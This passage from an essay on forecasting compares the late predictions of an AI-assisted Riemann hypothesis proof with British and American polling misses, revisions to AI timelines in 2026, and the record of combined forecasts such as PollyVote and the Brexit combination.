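| Metaculus (61 people) | November 2025 | Anyone solves another | Median September 2031 |
| Metaculus (21 people) | November 2025 | Riemann proof | Median December 2059 |
| Manifold (16 traders) | February 2026 | Riemann proof in a leading journal | 25% by 2028 |
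| Metaculus | July 2026 | Riemann proof | 2040s |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | A further Millennium solution by the end of 2026 | 10% |
| Terence Tao, mathematician | October 2026 | AI-assisted Riemann proof | 2050 |
| Metaculus | Days before the announcement | Riemann proof | 2035 |
| Claude | November 2026 | Riemann proof within 40 days | 0.05% |

Every forecast put the Riemann proof later than it came. Forecasts for the next Millennium problem were more mixed, and the largest Metaculus crowd thought a solution before 2028 more likely than not. Thin markets deserve little weight, as the two Manifold markets from July 2025 show. Their questions were practically the same, but their prices were 24 points apart.

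A few individuals also expected results early. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year to a year and a half. Later press reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved it about two months after that period ended. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". On Aaronson's blog, a commenter had bet another reader a penny that someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027.

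When thousands of people make bold predictions about AI, some will be right by luck, so these successes are weak evidence of whom to trust next time. Hassabis's statement is more interesting because other forecasters had to decide how much weight to give it. According to LEAP's report, panellists with high forecasts often cited it as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

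Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. His forecast depended most on how seriously he took Hassabis. He gave a 40% chance by 2030, about twice the median of either the experts or the superforecasters. Todd, whose forecasts were usually bolder than most, gave 7% by December 2027.

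### Correcting for unequal questions

Some of the Metaculus forecasts were out of date. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't keep revising their answers, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. The median may barely move even when many people update. If 60 out of 100 people chose dates after 2040 and never revised them, the other 40 can all move to 2028 and the median will still be after 2040. But old answers can't explain Tao's estimate, which came about two weeks after OpenAI's October release.

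The choice of problem matters even more. In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was 2031 for the next Millennium problem to be solved and 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. These dates are compatible because the first only requires the easiest of six problems to be solved. The early optimists had mostly forecast a solution to something like Navier–Stokes, and their success in September doesn't show that they would have been right about Riemann.

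The questions also differed over who had to do the work. According to Quanta Magazine, Alpöge's expertise played a major role in repeated attempts to get closer to the result, until Claude surpassed him. Mathematicians also contributed to the Navier–Stokes solution. A strict judge could therefore say that no AI "operating independently" has yet solved a Millennium problem. But the Metaculus question about Riemann didn't require AI at all. Months earlier, the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared with colleagues a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI. He says it is far from ready. If it is correct, forecasters were also too pessimistic about what mathematicians could do without AI.

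Finally, LEAP's panellists were forecasting a decision by the Clay Institute. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that computer verification alone isn't enough, because mathematicians must also understand the proof. No solution announced in autumn 2026 can meet the two-year rule before autumn 2028. The median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be scored as slightly too high, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027.

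The same rule makes the panel's longer forecast look better. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture was awarded more than seven years after the proof was published. Someone who expected a similar delay and gave a 60% chance of recognition by 2040 was in effect giving a 60% chance of a solution by about 2033. Some panellists with low forecasts stressed the waiting period, but we can't tell from the published medians how much each person allowed for it. A government that used the 10% forecast to estimate when AI could solve such problems would have misread it.

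### The arithmetic of an event with no date

An election forecast applies to one known day, whereas forecasts of a proof often give only a median date. Converting a median into a probability for the next month requires an assumption about how the chance is spread over time. The simplest is that the event has the same chance each year until it happens. If the median is *m* years away, then

chance within *t* years = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

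Metaculus's median date for a proof, 2035, was about nine years away. At a constant rate, that implies a 7.4% chance in one year (1 − 2^(−1/9)) and a 0.8% chance in 40 days. On this forecast, a proof in the last weeks of 2026 was unlikely but possible.

The assumption of a constant rate could be wrong in either direction. If AI is improving, the yearly chance of a solution should rise, which makes a solution in the near future less likely than the formula implies. But if nobody knows whether AI is already good enough, much of the chance belongs in the near future, when somebody first tries. In June 2026, forecasters on one of the Metaculus questions gave a median of December 2035 for a solution by AI alone, and a 26.5% chance of one before 2030. The formula gives 23%, so a constant rate describes their beliefs fairly well.

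The same assumption shows how much chance each forecast left for what happened, as early as it happened.

| Forecast | Outcome | Time it took | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, about 2054 | Navier–Stokes | 21 months | 4% |
| Metaculus, 58% before 2028 | Navier–Stokes | 20 months | 38% |
| Manifold, 55% by end of 2029 | Navier–Stokes | 14 months | 19% |
| Manifold, 31% by end of 2029 | Navier–Stokes | 14 months | 9% |
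| LEAP experts, 10% by 2027 | Navier–Stokes | 12 months | 4% |
| Metaculus, September 2031 | Navier–Stokes | 10 months | 9% |
| Metaculus, December 2059 | Riemann | 12 months | 2% |

These figures are rough, and the LEAP row is unfair to the panel because of the Clay rules, but they put the miss in proportion. The AI researchers' median was 28 years too late, but it is compatible with a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. For comparison, Princeton's final forecast gave Trump a 7% chance. A median far in the future can come from someone who is very uncertain about the date or from someone who is sure that nothing will happen before 2050, and the survey's median doesn't distinguish between them.

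Claude's 0.05% was much worse. At a constant rate, a 0.05% chance in 40 days implies a median about 150 years away. Claude also called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated", which would include the Metaculus crowd's 0.8%. A forecast of 0.5% corresponds to a median 15 years away. Other AI models had been similarly doubtful in May 2026, when Opper published their votes on whether a language model would solve a Millennium problem before 2035. Kimi K2.5 voted no on the grounds that such problems need fundamental conceptual breakthroughs.

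The expert panel's figures imply a chance of about 4% a year until 2030, rising to about 7% a year in the 2030s. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years since the prizes began, which is also 4% a year. The median expert therefore in effect predicted that recognised solutions would arrive at the old human rate for the rest of the decade. Many panellists with low forecasts cited that record. Mayland thought this base rate was too high, because the problems are on average about 100 years old. One solution to seven problems in 100 years is a rate of 0.14% per problem per year, or just under 1% a year for the six that remained.

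Both calculations use a record made without capable AI. The panellists who ignored base rates, or argued that AI had changed the process, were closer to the truth here.

Metaculus forecasters seem to have treated 2025 and early 2026 as uneventful. In January 2025 they gave a 39% chance of a solution by AI alone before 2030. With no news, the shorter time remaining would have lowered that to about 30% by June 2026, but it fell to 26.5%. In those months AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model had resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Fewer than 20 people were forecasting on either date, so the drop may reflect a change in who took part, but a figure this low is still hard to justify after those results.

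### What could have warned forecasters

The clearest warning came from FrontierMath, where the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% nine months later. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert had expected a best score of 75% by 2030. Anyone whose forecast for open problems depended on slow progress on FrontierMath had good reason to revise it by September.

This rise was less of a break from the earlier trend than it looks. In the usual model of test results, if all the questions were equally hard, a score of 2% (the record before OpenAI's o3) would put ability at −3.9 relative to their difficulty, 40% at −0.4 and 94% at +2.8. Ability therefore rose by 3.5 units in 2025 and 3.2 units in the next nine months, about a fifth faster per month. On this rough measure, AI's mathematical ability was growing at close to its earlier pace when it reached the level needed to solve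 famous open problems, which is more like a threshold crossing than a discontinuity.

Forecasters did not know how capable an AI had to be to solve an open problem, because nobody knows how difficult such a problem is until someone solves it. A good forecast of ability was therefore not enough to predict success, as was also the case with the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, and panellists with low forecasts tended to make a similar argument.

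After the Riemann proof, some people suggested that the problem had been easier than expected. Häggström thinks this is mostly an attempt to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion. He quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who accepted the point but replied that better methods for building AI might also be easier to find than expected. Still, the suggestion is a reasonable explanation of the forecasting error. An early proof is evidence both that AI is stronger than forecasters thought and that the problem was easier, and we can't separate the two explanations using one proof.

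Experts also reasoned from how a person would do the work. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt offered three-to-one odds that AI would not be able to write papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, on its own by 2030, a bet that made sense for him only if he thought the chance was below 25%. He conceded in August 2026, before any such paper existed, because he expected one very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt says he was right that models lacked abilities that mathematicians rely on, but some of these were easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models were so far beyond people in other respects.

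The partial results on the zeta function are the warnings most likely to look obvious in hindsight. In August, Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It soon gave up on that, but it raised the share of zeros known to have a real part of 1/2 from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. A list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics names two kinds of result as progress towards the hypothesis: showing that 100% of the zeros have a real part of 1/2, or that none has a real part above 0.99999. The August result was a step towards the first, and a proof in October surpassed the second by showing that no zero has a real part above 0.875.

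Leading mathematicians did not think the August result meant a proof was near. James Maynard of Oxford said that even a great optimist would see "no pathway" from those methods to the hypothesis itself, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Alpöge finished the proof 14 weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Maynard may still have been right about the methods, because the successful argument derives from a different one by Sergei Stepanov. Alpöge's timeline begins with a related OpenAI result from 6 October. If that was the starting point, a route to the proof became visible only 41 days before Alpöge finished it.

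Tao, one of the most accomplished living mathematicians, suggested 2050 during those 41 days. The night before the announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson, a computer scientist, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He sensibly replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, citing October's result, but he didn't predict a date.

The starting chance of a full proof within 40 days was 0.8%. If a partial result like October's is five times as likely when a full proof is coming within weeks as when it isn't, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 4%. To raise it to 50%, the partial result would have to be about 120 times as likely. Mathematics has many partial results that led nowhere for decades, so a factor that large would be hard to defend without inside knowledge. In October, a careful outsider could have concluded that the chance had risen from negligible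 to a few percent, which was high enough to justify preparing for a proof but too low to predict one.

When Claude reviewed its error, it identified another clue it had missed. People rarely ask for the chance of a Riemann proof in the next 40 days unless they have heard something, so the question was evidence that a proof might already exist. Metaculus users had a similar problem, because Alpöge's proof was probably already complete when the site last showed 2035, just before the announcement.

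### Why a proof is not like a vote

As in 2016, most forecasters erred in the same direction. Their agreement was again poor evidence that they were right, since they could all see the same benchmarks and the same long record of human failure. It would also be wrong to count each row of the table as a separate forecasting failure, because one development, AI that could do original mathematics, made all of those forecasts too late.

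The misses of 2016 and 2026 should be judged differently. Polls in 2016 measured voting intentions, which would decide the result, and were off by a few points in a near-even race. No test in 2026 measured how close a model was to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians also had no close precedent, since a person had solved the only earlier Millennium problem, while British and American pollsters had decades of elections to learn from.

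Unlike the timing of a vote, the timing of a mathematical result depends on someone's effort. An AI company decides privately when to attempt a famous problem and how much computing power to use on it, so a forecaster who knows exactly what a model can do may still get the date wrong.

Everyone agreed by the morning after each vote that Leave and Trump had won, but forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis have no single date by which to score them. The proof existed on 16 November, the public heard of it on the 20th, and independent checkers confirmed it on the 21st. A journal may publish it years later, and the Clay Institute may take longer still to accept it. A prediction of "by 2027" could therefore be right if scored by the date of the proof and wrong if scored by the date of publication.

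The lack of a fixed date also changes what counts as a bad forecast. Someone who gave Trump a 1% chance was badly wrong, but almost any sensible forecast of an undated event gives a low probability to any particular 40 days. Even a forecaster who thought there was a 50% chance of a proof each year would have given only 7% for the 40 days in which it arrived.

The remedy is to score every window, including those in which nothing happens. On the log score, where lower is better, a forecaster who says 50% a year gets 2.6 for the window with the proof, and one who says 7.4% a year gets 4.8. Each quiet window before that adds 0.08 to the first forecaster's score and 0.01 to the second's, so the first forecaster's advantage would disappear after 32 quiet windows, or about three and a half years. Saying 50% a year would therefore beat saying 7.4% for someone who started in early 2025 but not for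 someone who started in 2020, although both would have looked equally prescient on 20 November.

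## What forecasters do after a miss: repair, overcorrection and the next surprise

After a big miss, forecasters have to decide how much to change. Pollsters revised their methods after 2015 and again after 2016, and in November 2026 several people who forecast AI moved their predicted dates earlier by years. At least one of the pollsters' revisions created a new error, so the AI revisions deserve a close look.

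### Was 2016 abnormal?

The national polls of the period were about as accurate as those of earlier decades. Jennings and Wlezien (2018), in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, collected 30,916 polls on 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. For the 220 elections with polls in the final week, they averaged those polls and compared each party's share with the result. The average error was 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s and 2.0 points after 2000. In 11 countries with regular polling since 1977, the error fell by about 0.8 points over 40 years, even though far fewer people now answer surveys.

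Polls missed the main parties' vote shares by an average of 2.6 points across 11 elections from May 2015 to June 2017, compared with 2.3 points for large parties in earlier decades. The 11 elections included Trump's victory and two British general elections that embarrassed pollsters.

The study left out referendums and polls of individual American states, so it does not cover the polls that misled people most in 2016. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), an inquiry for the pollsters' association AAPOR, found that state polls in 2016 missed the presidential lead by an average of 5.7 points, the largest average error in the seven elections from 2000 to 2024.

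People hear about polling errors mainly when the favourite loses. Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, noted that polls had been nearly as inaccurate in other elections but drew less attention because they indicated the right winner.

Judging polls only by upsets makes them look less accurate and more biased than they are. Suppose the favourite leads by two points in every race, and polling errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of four points. Across all races, the polls miss by an average of 3.2 points, and errors in the two directions cancel out. In the 31% of races that end in an upset, the polls miss by an average of 4.6 points and always overstate the favourite's lead.

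The same selective memory can distort views of AI forecasting. Far more people will remember that forecasters missed the Riemann proof than that AI Digest's readers were almost exactly right about FrontierMath a year in advance.

### The British overcorrection

The final polls before the 2015 general election had the Conservatives and Labour tied at 34% on average, but the Conservatives won by 38% to 31%. Sturgis's inquiry mainly blamed samples with too many Labour voters, but it also advised pollsters to rely less on people's own estimates of how likely they were to vote.

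Most companies then changed how they estimated turnout, according to the British Polling Council, the industry's self-regulating body. In 2015, the pollster ICM had counted someone who gave themselves a 5 out of 10 chance of voting as half a voter. In 2017, it set each age and class group's turnout to its 2015 level.

Another company, ComRes, built a model that predicted turnout from age and social class. When it applied the model to its old polls, its final 2015 poll showed the Conservatives five points ahead, close to their actual lead of seven. ComRes was confident that the model was the most important change it could make. But it had built the model to fix the error in that poll, so the test was weak evidence of how the model would do at the next election. In June 2017, ComRes's final poll had the Conservatives ahead by ten points, and they won by 2.5.

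Most of its competitors made a similar mistake. The British Polling Council (2017) lists nine final polls, all of which understated Labour, by an average of 5.2 points. Their average for the Conservatives was almost exactly right. An analysis in The Conversation found that respondents had favoured the Conservatives by only one point before any adjustment, while the published polls had them ahead by eight. The adjustments had increased the error in the lead from about 1.5 points to more than five.

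Raw data still isn't a good forecast, because the samples had too few young and working-class people. But the most accurate of the nine polls came from Survation, which had kept its telephone method from 2015 and put the Conservatives one point ahead. Survation says the method had produced a nearly perfect poll in 2015, which the company did not publish before the count.

In evidence recorded in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Political Polling Committee* (2020), Sturgis later called it "a bit of an irony" that his inquiry's advice had helped make the 2017 polls worse. The new models assumed that each group would turn out at the same rate as before, but those rates changed.

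Two days before the vote, *Who will turnout and who will not?* (Sturgis and Jennings, 2017) had warned that turnout could be the pollsters' weak point because young and old voters now differed more in which party they supported. Suppose young people are 25% of voters but a model counts them as 20%. If Labour's lead is ten points higher among the young than among everyone else, the model understates Labour's overall lead by half a point. If it is 40 points higher, the model understates the overall lead by two points.

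By the 2019 election, many of the companies with the most aggressive turnout models had undone their changes. The final polls were the most accurate since 2005, according to the British Polling Council, with the Conservatives 1.4 points too low and Labour half a point too high. Fisher told the Lords committee that the best pollsters had also corrected for people forgetting that they had voted Labour in 2017. Sturgis was less sure why the polls had done well. Nobody holds an inquiry when the polls are right, and the election may simply have been easier to call.

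Commentators had prepared for a repeat of 2017, when polls understated Labour. Fisher recalled much discussion of whether that might be happening again, but hardly any of whether polls might be understating the Conservatives, as they had in 2015. Many people were surprised by the comfortable Conservative majority, although it was well within the polls' usual error.

### American repairs, from education to past votes

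After 2016, American pollsters' main repair was to weight by education, which was sensible but insufficient. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022), a report for AAPOR, found that 92% of the 2020 state presidential polls that described their adjustments weighted by education. Yet the error in the national polls that year was the largest in 40 years. By Pasek and colleagues' figures, national polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by 3.7 points, whereas they had overstated Hillary Clinton's by 1.0 in 2016. State polls were slightly more accurate than in 2016 but leaned further towards the Democrat.

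The inquiry ruled out several explanations. Few voters decided late, and those who did had not favoured Trump. Among people who said they would vote, supporters of the two candidates were equally likely to do so. The polls overstated support for Democrats by even more in races for senator and governor, so embarrassment about supporting Trump was not the main cause.

Clinton and colleagues suspected that the Republicans who answered polls were less loyal to Trump than the ones who refused. Weighting can't fix this, even if it gives the poll the right share of Republicans. Suppose Republicans are 40% of voters, and 94% of them back Trump, but only 90% of those who answer polls do. If the Republicans who don't back Trump all back Biden, the poll overstates Biden's lead by 3.2 points. To test this explanation, the researchers would have needed to know how the people who refused had voted.

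By 2024, nearly 70% of national polls were weighting by party or past vote, according to a Pew analysis cited in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Neal Rothschild, 2026). If Trump's earlier voters are reluctant to answer, giving more weight to the ones who do can correct the shortfall. The state presidential polls of 2024 had an average error of 3.0 points, the smallest since 1944, but they still leaned towards the Democrat for the third presidential election in a row.

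Pasek and colleagues warned that pollsters who forced their samples to match the previous electorate could miss changes in who votes. Something like that happened in the November 2026 midterms. Polls in the last three weeks had the Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the national House vote, but the party was heading for a win of about 14 (Morris, 2026, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*). Democrats also beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races.

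Morris, who publishes polls himself, thinks turnout explains most of the error. Trump won the 2024 popular vote by 1.5 points, but 2026 voters had backed Kamala Harris by about five. In Morris's own surveys, respondents who said they would definitely vote had backed her by almost the same margin, 5.2 points, and favoured the Democrats for the House by 15.2. Pollsters who relied most on past voting to predict who would turn out seem to have done worst. Comparing respondents' 2024 votes with those of the actual electorate can't rule out every sampling problem, since it would miss Trump voters who had switched sides and then declined to answer.

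So asking people whether they would vote worked well in 2026, although Sturgis's inquiry had criticised the practice. But in 2024, Pasek and colleagues had found that companies that modelled turnout or used voting records did better than those that relied on respondents' own predictions. Whether a model based on past turnout helps or hurts depends on how closely the electorate resembles the last one.

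| Election | What many pollsters had changed | Error in the average lead |
|---|---|---|
| UK 2015 | – | 7 points towards Labour |
| UK 2017 | Turnout models | 5.4 towards the Conservatives |
| UK 2019 | Undid some turnout changes | 1.9 towards Labour |
| US 2016, national | – | 1.0 towards Clinton |
| US 2020, national | Weighting by education | 3.7 towards Biden |
| US 2024, national | More use of past votes | 2.5 towards Harris |
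| US 2026, House vote | More use of past votes | About 5 towards the Republicans |

The 2026 error got a mixed reception because most polls had the right winner. Political Wire's *Polling Experts Hail 'Great Night'* (2026) quotes a Guardian report in which experts praised the polls for predicting the Democratic wave. But polling averages had the wrong leader in the Texas governor's race and South Carolina's Senate race (Stevenson, 2026, *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*). In the six closest Senate races, pollsters' average errors ranged from 2.1 points for The New York Times and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson (Stevenson, 2026, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*). Every miss of more than five points understated the Democrats, who won all six races.

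Before the vote, many people expected the polls to understate Republicans again. But if the direction of polling error is like a coin flip, polls will err the same way in three presidential elections in a row a quarter of the time. The midterm polls of 2018 and 2022 had shown almost no lean.

### AI timelines in 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts repeatedly in 2026. The table gives two of its authors' median dates for an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher. An automated coder would be worth more to a company than its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher, which is a harder milestone, is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers.

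| When | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, *AI 2027*. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but scores on a test of software repair were behind it, and AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted.

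Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the change in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR's revised tasks and results from new models had led them to think that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, not every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a personal judgment, unlike the new doubling time, which came from measurements that anyone could check. On a simple extrapolation, the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from the forecast.

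In August, Lifland and colleagues said their timelines had changed little, though Kokotajlo's median had moved by more than six months. Lifland put an 80% chance on an automated coder arriving between June 2027 and October 2070.

After METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland and his colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The speed-up of AI research, which had lagged behind the scenario in February, now appeared to be five months ahead of it.

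Others revised their forecasts the same month. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

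Erdil still expected a longer wait, giving a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate on 27 November, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. But he also gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself in an intelligence explosion and become better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts disagree substantially, but by less than comparing 2027 with 2040 suggests.

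### Telling an update from an overreaction

A large revision isn't necessarily an overreaction. Under Bayes' rule, its proper size depends on how much more likely the new evidence is under one view than under another.

Suppose a forecaster gave a superhuman AI researcher a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, then raised that to 60% after reading METR's report. The odds have gone from 1:3 to 3:2, a factor of 4.5. The change is justified only if such a report was at least 4.5 times as likely in a world where the milestone arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. If the report had a 60% chance of appearing in the first case, it could have had no more than about a 13% chance in the second.

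That estimate may be too low, since extra computing power or measurement error could produce a similar report in the slower world. If the chance of such a report in the slower world was 30%, the report was only twice as likely in the fast world, and the forecaster should have stopped at 40%.

The same reasoning can justify different reactions to the Riemann proof. Forecasters who thought AI could master mathematics long before most other work, because computers can check proofs, had little reason to change their forecast date for full automation. But anyone who thought original mathematics would be among the last human skills AI would match had to change that date a lot.

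Forecasters should also ask whether they could have predicted the direction of their own revisions. If they expect to be more confident next month, they should be more confident now. In April, August and November, Kokotajlo revised his forecasts to earlier dates, which might suggest that he was updating too slowly. But three revisions, like three elections, are weak evidence of a pattern, and the sizes of the revisions matter as well as their directions.

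Suppose superhuman AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2028 and an 80% chance of arriving in 2040, which gives an average date of mid-2037. The fast case has a 50% chance of producing a clear warning this year, and the slow case has no chance of producing one. If the year passes quietly, the chance of the fast case falls to 11%, and the average date moves about one year later. If the warning comes, the date moves almost ten years earlier. A quiet year is nine times as likely as a warning, so the expected change is zero. A rational forecaster could therefore move the date slightly later for several years and then much earlier.

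Repeatedly discounting a source that later proves right is a better sign of underreaction. Kokotajlo may have done this with the surveys of Anthropic's staff, if METR's estimate holds up. Bringing the date forward another year just because recent revisions have all gone that way would repeat the mistake of those who expected the 2026 polls to understate Republicans.

Repairs also need to be tested on evidence other than what prompted them, and ComRes's turnout model had no such test. Lifland and colleagues' model gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher when filtered to runs that matched an estimated 1.7-fold speed-up in November. Requiring the runs to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well made the date later, because AI's contribution grew too fast in most of the runs that matched November alone.

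Finally, forecasters who move together may be reacting to a single piece of evidence. In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave median dates for an automated coder that were spread over more than two years. By November they agreed on 2027 for a harder milestone, and they named METR's report as the biggest single influence. American polls had converged similarly in 2024. Pasek and colleagues found no evidence that pollsters had copied one another and thought the agreement probably came from wider use of the same political variables. Two years later, polls that relied on past votes erred together.

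Patel's revision relied heavily on mathematics, so it adds more to the case than another revision based on METR's report would. But the same improvement in AI models could lie behind both. To find out how much separate evidence there is, one could ask each forecaster what date they would give if METR cut its estimate from 2 to 1.3. If most would return to their August dates, their agreement in November adds little to METR's report.

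## What combining different methods can do, and what it cannot

Forecasters who all rely on METR's report cannot correct one another if the report is wrong. The usual remedy is to average forecasts based on different evidence, so that some of the errors cancel. Election forecasters have long done this, and the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election were both hard tests of the method.

### PollyVote's method and record

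In 2016, PollyVote averaged the forecasts within each of six methods, then averaged the six results with equal weights. This keeps a method with many forecasts from dominating the result. Graefe and colleagues scored 18 econometric models that year but knew of only one market that predicted vote shares, the Iowa Electronic Markets. The market would have had about 5% of the weight in a plain average of those 19 forecasts, but in PollyVote it had as much weight as all 18 models together.

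The error of an averaged forecast is never larger than the average error of the forecasts in it. It is smaller only if the actual result falls between the forecasts, which *Combining forecasts* (2014), by the PollyVote team, calls bracketing. If one forecast is 3 points too high and another is 1 point too low, they miss by 2 points on average, but their average misses by 1. If they are 3 points and 1 point too high, their average is 2 points too high, the same as their average error.

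The table shows average errors over the last 100 days before each election. A plus sign means the method overestimated Clinton. Index models score the candidates on things like their biographies and how well voters expect them to handle the issues.

| Method | Average error, 1992–2012 (points) | Average error, 2016 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | 2.8 | +1.5 |
| Econometric models | 2.5 | −1.5 |
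| Experts (since 2004) | 1.5 | +2.1 |
| Index models (since 2008) | 1.4 | +2.6 |
| Prediction market | 1.3 | +4.8 |
| Citizens' expectations | 1.2 | +1.1 |
| *PollyVote* | *1.0* | *+1.9* |

In 2016 PollyVote's error was 1.9 points, while its six component methods had an average error of 2.3. The whole gain came from the econometric models, the only method that underestimated Clinton. If they had overestimated her by 1.5 points instead, the average of the six forecasts would also have missed by 2.3 points.

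Leaving out the prediction market would have helped more, since the other five errors average only 1.2 points. But nobody had a good reason to do that beforehand, because the market had been the second most accurate method in earlier elections. The econometric models went from second worst in those elections to second best in 2016. Graefe and colleagues found a correlation of −0.4 between the methods' accuracy in earlier elections and in 2016. Six methods are too few to show that past success predicts failure, but the result offers no support for relying on whichever method did best last time.

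Over the seven elections from 1992 to 2016, PollyVote's average error was 1.1 points, against 1.2 for citizens' expectations and 2.6 for polls. Its lead over the best single method is tiny, and its team reconstructed the forecasts for the first three elections afterwards. Combining methods is more useful to someone who has to choose a method in advance and might choose badly. Fisher records that PollyVote predicted 323 electoral votes for Clinton in 2016, so combining did not prevent the most important mistake that year, which was predicting the wrong winner.

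The project changed its method after that election. According to PollyVote's *Evidence-based election forecasting since 2004*, markets, experts and citizens now form a single component called "expectations", so they no longer count three times. The team also added naive forecasts, such as an even split of the vote. Graefe (2023), in *Embrace the differences*, found that these changes reduced the average error across the five elections from 2004 to 2020 by 8%, to 0.8 points. He concluded that forecasters should choose components more for their diversity than for their past accuracy.

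Four of those five elections had taken place before the team changed the method, so this was mostly a test on old data, like ComRes's test of its turnout model. The revised version did worse in 2024. A month before the vote, it predicted that Kamala Harris would get 50.8% of the two-party vote. She got 49.19%, according to East Carolina University's *DR. LOCKERBIE’S 2024 PRESIDENTIAL ELECTION FORECAST*. The error of 1.6 points was twice the average in Graefe's test.

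### The Brexit combination

Fisher combined forecasts of the referendum because earlier referendums were too different to be a reliable guide and the polls had just failed in the 2015 general election. He and Shorrocks followed PollyVote's example and did not exclude any forecast for poor quality.

Combining the forecasts barely improved accuracy, because all of them leaned towards Remain. The seven forecasts of Remain's share averaged 53.3%, which was 5.2 points too high, and their average individual error was also 5.2 points. The combined probability of 66.5% for Remain has a Brier score of 0.442 (lower is better), compared with an average of 0.449 for the seven separate probabilities.

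Combining methods made the EU referendum forecast less accurate. Five days before the vote, *Updated combined EU Referendum Forecast* (Fisher and Shorrocks, 2016) had Remain at 48.5% based on the polls, less than half a point from the eventual result. The other six methods put Remain between 50.5% and 55.6%, which raised the combined forecast to 52.6%, with a 62.3% chance of a Remain victory. Fisher later judged that the polls had been the best indicator, but relying on them alone in June 2016 would have meant ignoring their failure at the 2015 general election.

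The components also overlapped. Elections Etc's *Combined Forecast method* lists two websites, Number Cruncher Politics and Elections Etc itself, as sources of both polling averages and poll-based models. One newspaper sweepstake supplied predictions for both the experts and the volunteers, and the forecast counted bookmakers separately from prediction markets. PollyVote's later remedy of grouping components would have made little difference here. Putting the two poll-based components in one group and the other five in a second lowers Remain's chance only from 66.5% to 65.2%.

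### More forecasters or more information

Averaging forecasts improves accuracy more when their errors are less correlated. The table applies the variance formula for an average to forecasts with a typical error of 2 points.

| Forecasts in the average | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| One | 2.00 |
| Two, correlation 0.8 | 1.90 |
| Any number, correlation 0.8 | At least 1.79 |
| Two, correlation 0.2 | 1.55 |
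| Two uncorrelated forecasts, one with an error of 3 | 1.80 |

Adding one forecast whose errors are mostly separate from the first's improves a combined forecast more than adding a million near-copies of the first. Even a clearly worse forecast, with a typical error of 3 points, helps about as much as the million near-copies if its errors are unrelated to the first's.

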